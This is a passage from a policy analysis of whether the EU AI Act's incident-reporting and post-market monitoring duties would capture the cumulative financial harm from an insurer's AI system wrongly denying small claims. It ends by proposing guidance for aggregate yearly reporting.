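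There is a reasonable argument for letting the total rise with volume. Suppose the insurer grew by taking over 40 million claims from competitors that left 0.3% of them wrongly denied. Wrongful denials among those claims used to cost members $12 million a year, and would cost them $6 million at the insurer's rate of 0.15%. The insurer's own total would be five times higher, but members overall would be better off. A fixed limit of $1.5 million could discourage the insurer from taking over those claims.

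That would be a good reason to choose a higher total, but the insurer should make the decision openly and include the new members. To keep the total from rising automatically with every new customer, the insurer could commit to reviewing its tolerance whenever volume has grown by 25% since the last review, and keep the old total until the panel agrees to a new one.

### Whether European incident reports would catch the total

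The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, or sell them under their own name, to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not decisions on claims, so the insurer's system might not be covered. Even if it were, most wrong denials would go unreported.

An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

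- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as incidents or malfunctions, but providers have to report them only if they lead to one of the outcomes the Act lists. A provider would have ten days to report a wrong denial that contributed to a member's death, but would not have to report one that cost a member $100.

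The draft interprets the other outcomes narrowly too. Harm to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test suits physical damage better than financial loss. Infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's analysis, concludes that providers need not report minor or one-off violations.

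The large-scale test covers some patterns of small errors. The Commission's examples include a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. If the insurer's wrong denials fell mostly on one ethnic group, the provider might have to report them together. But if the same 15,000 denials were spread across all members, they would probably not breach anyone's fundamental rights, even though members would lose the same $1.5 million.

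The Act also has a category of "widespread infringement", which covers breaches that harm people's collective interests in several countries. Under the draft guidance, a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident. The category therefore shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to two but adds no new reportable cases, so it doesn't serve as a rule for adding up small harms.

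A footnote in the draft says that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the harm's scale, scope and monetary value. On that basis, $1.5 million in losses might count as serious. But the footnote doesn't explain how to add up losses to different people, and a provider that didn't want to report could easily read it another way.

The Commission has a good reason for the narrow reading. If providers had to report every error, authorities would receive many reports that required no action, including thousands a year from the insurer alone. A single yearly report of the total would avoid this problem, but Article 73 doesn't require one.

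The Act's separate monitoring duty, in Article 72, comes closer. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from the companies that use them. A provider could use this data to build a log like the insurer's. However, the monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include an "appropriate" level of accuracy but no limit on total harm. A provider could therefore confirm that its system was still 99.5% accurate without ever working out the total harm from its errors.

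Neither duty applies yet to standalone high-risk systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, lists incident reporting among the duties that start for these systems in December 2027, and gives August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* instead lists both duties as in force for many of those products since August 2026. The discrepancy matters to makers of products such as machinery, but not to an insurer.

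The Commission could still close much of the gap through guidance. According to a document on IPEX, an information exchange for parliaments in the EU, guidelines on monitoring high-risk systems were in preparation. The guidelines could recommend that each provider collect from the companies using its system the number of uses, a sampled error rate and an estimate of the average harm, and that it tell the authorities when the total exceeds a limit set in advance. The provider of the insurer's system would then report one figure a year for wrong denials, alongside any deaths it had to report individually.
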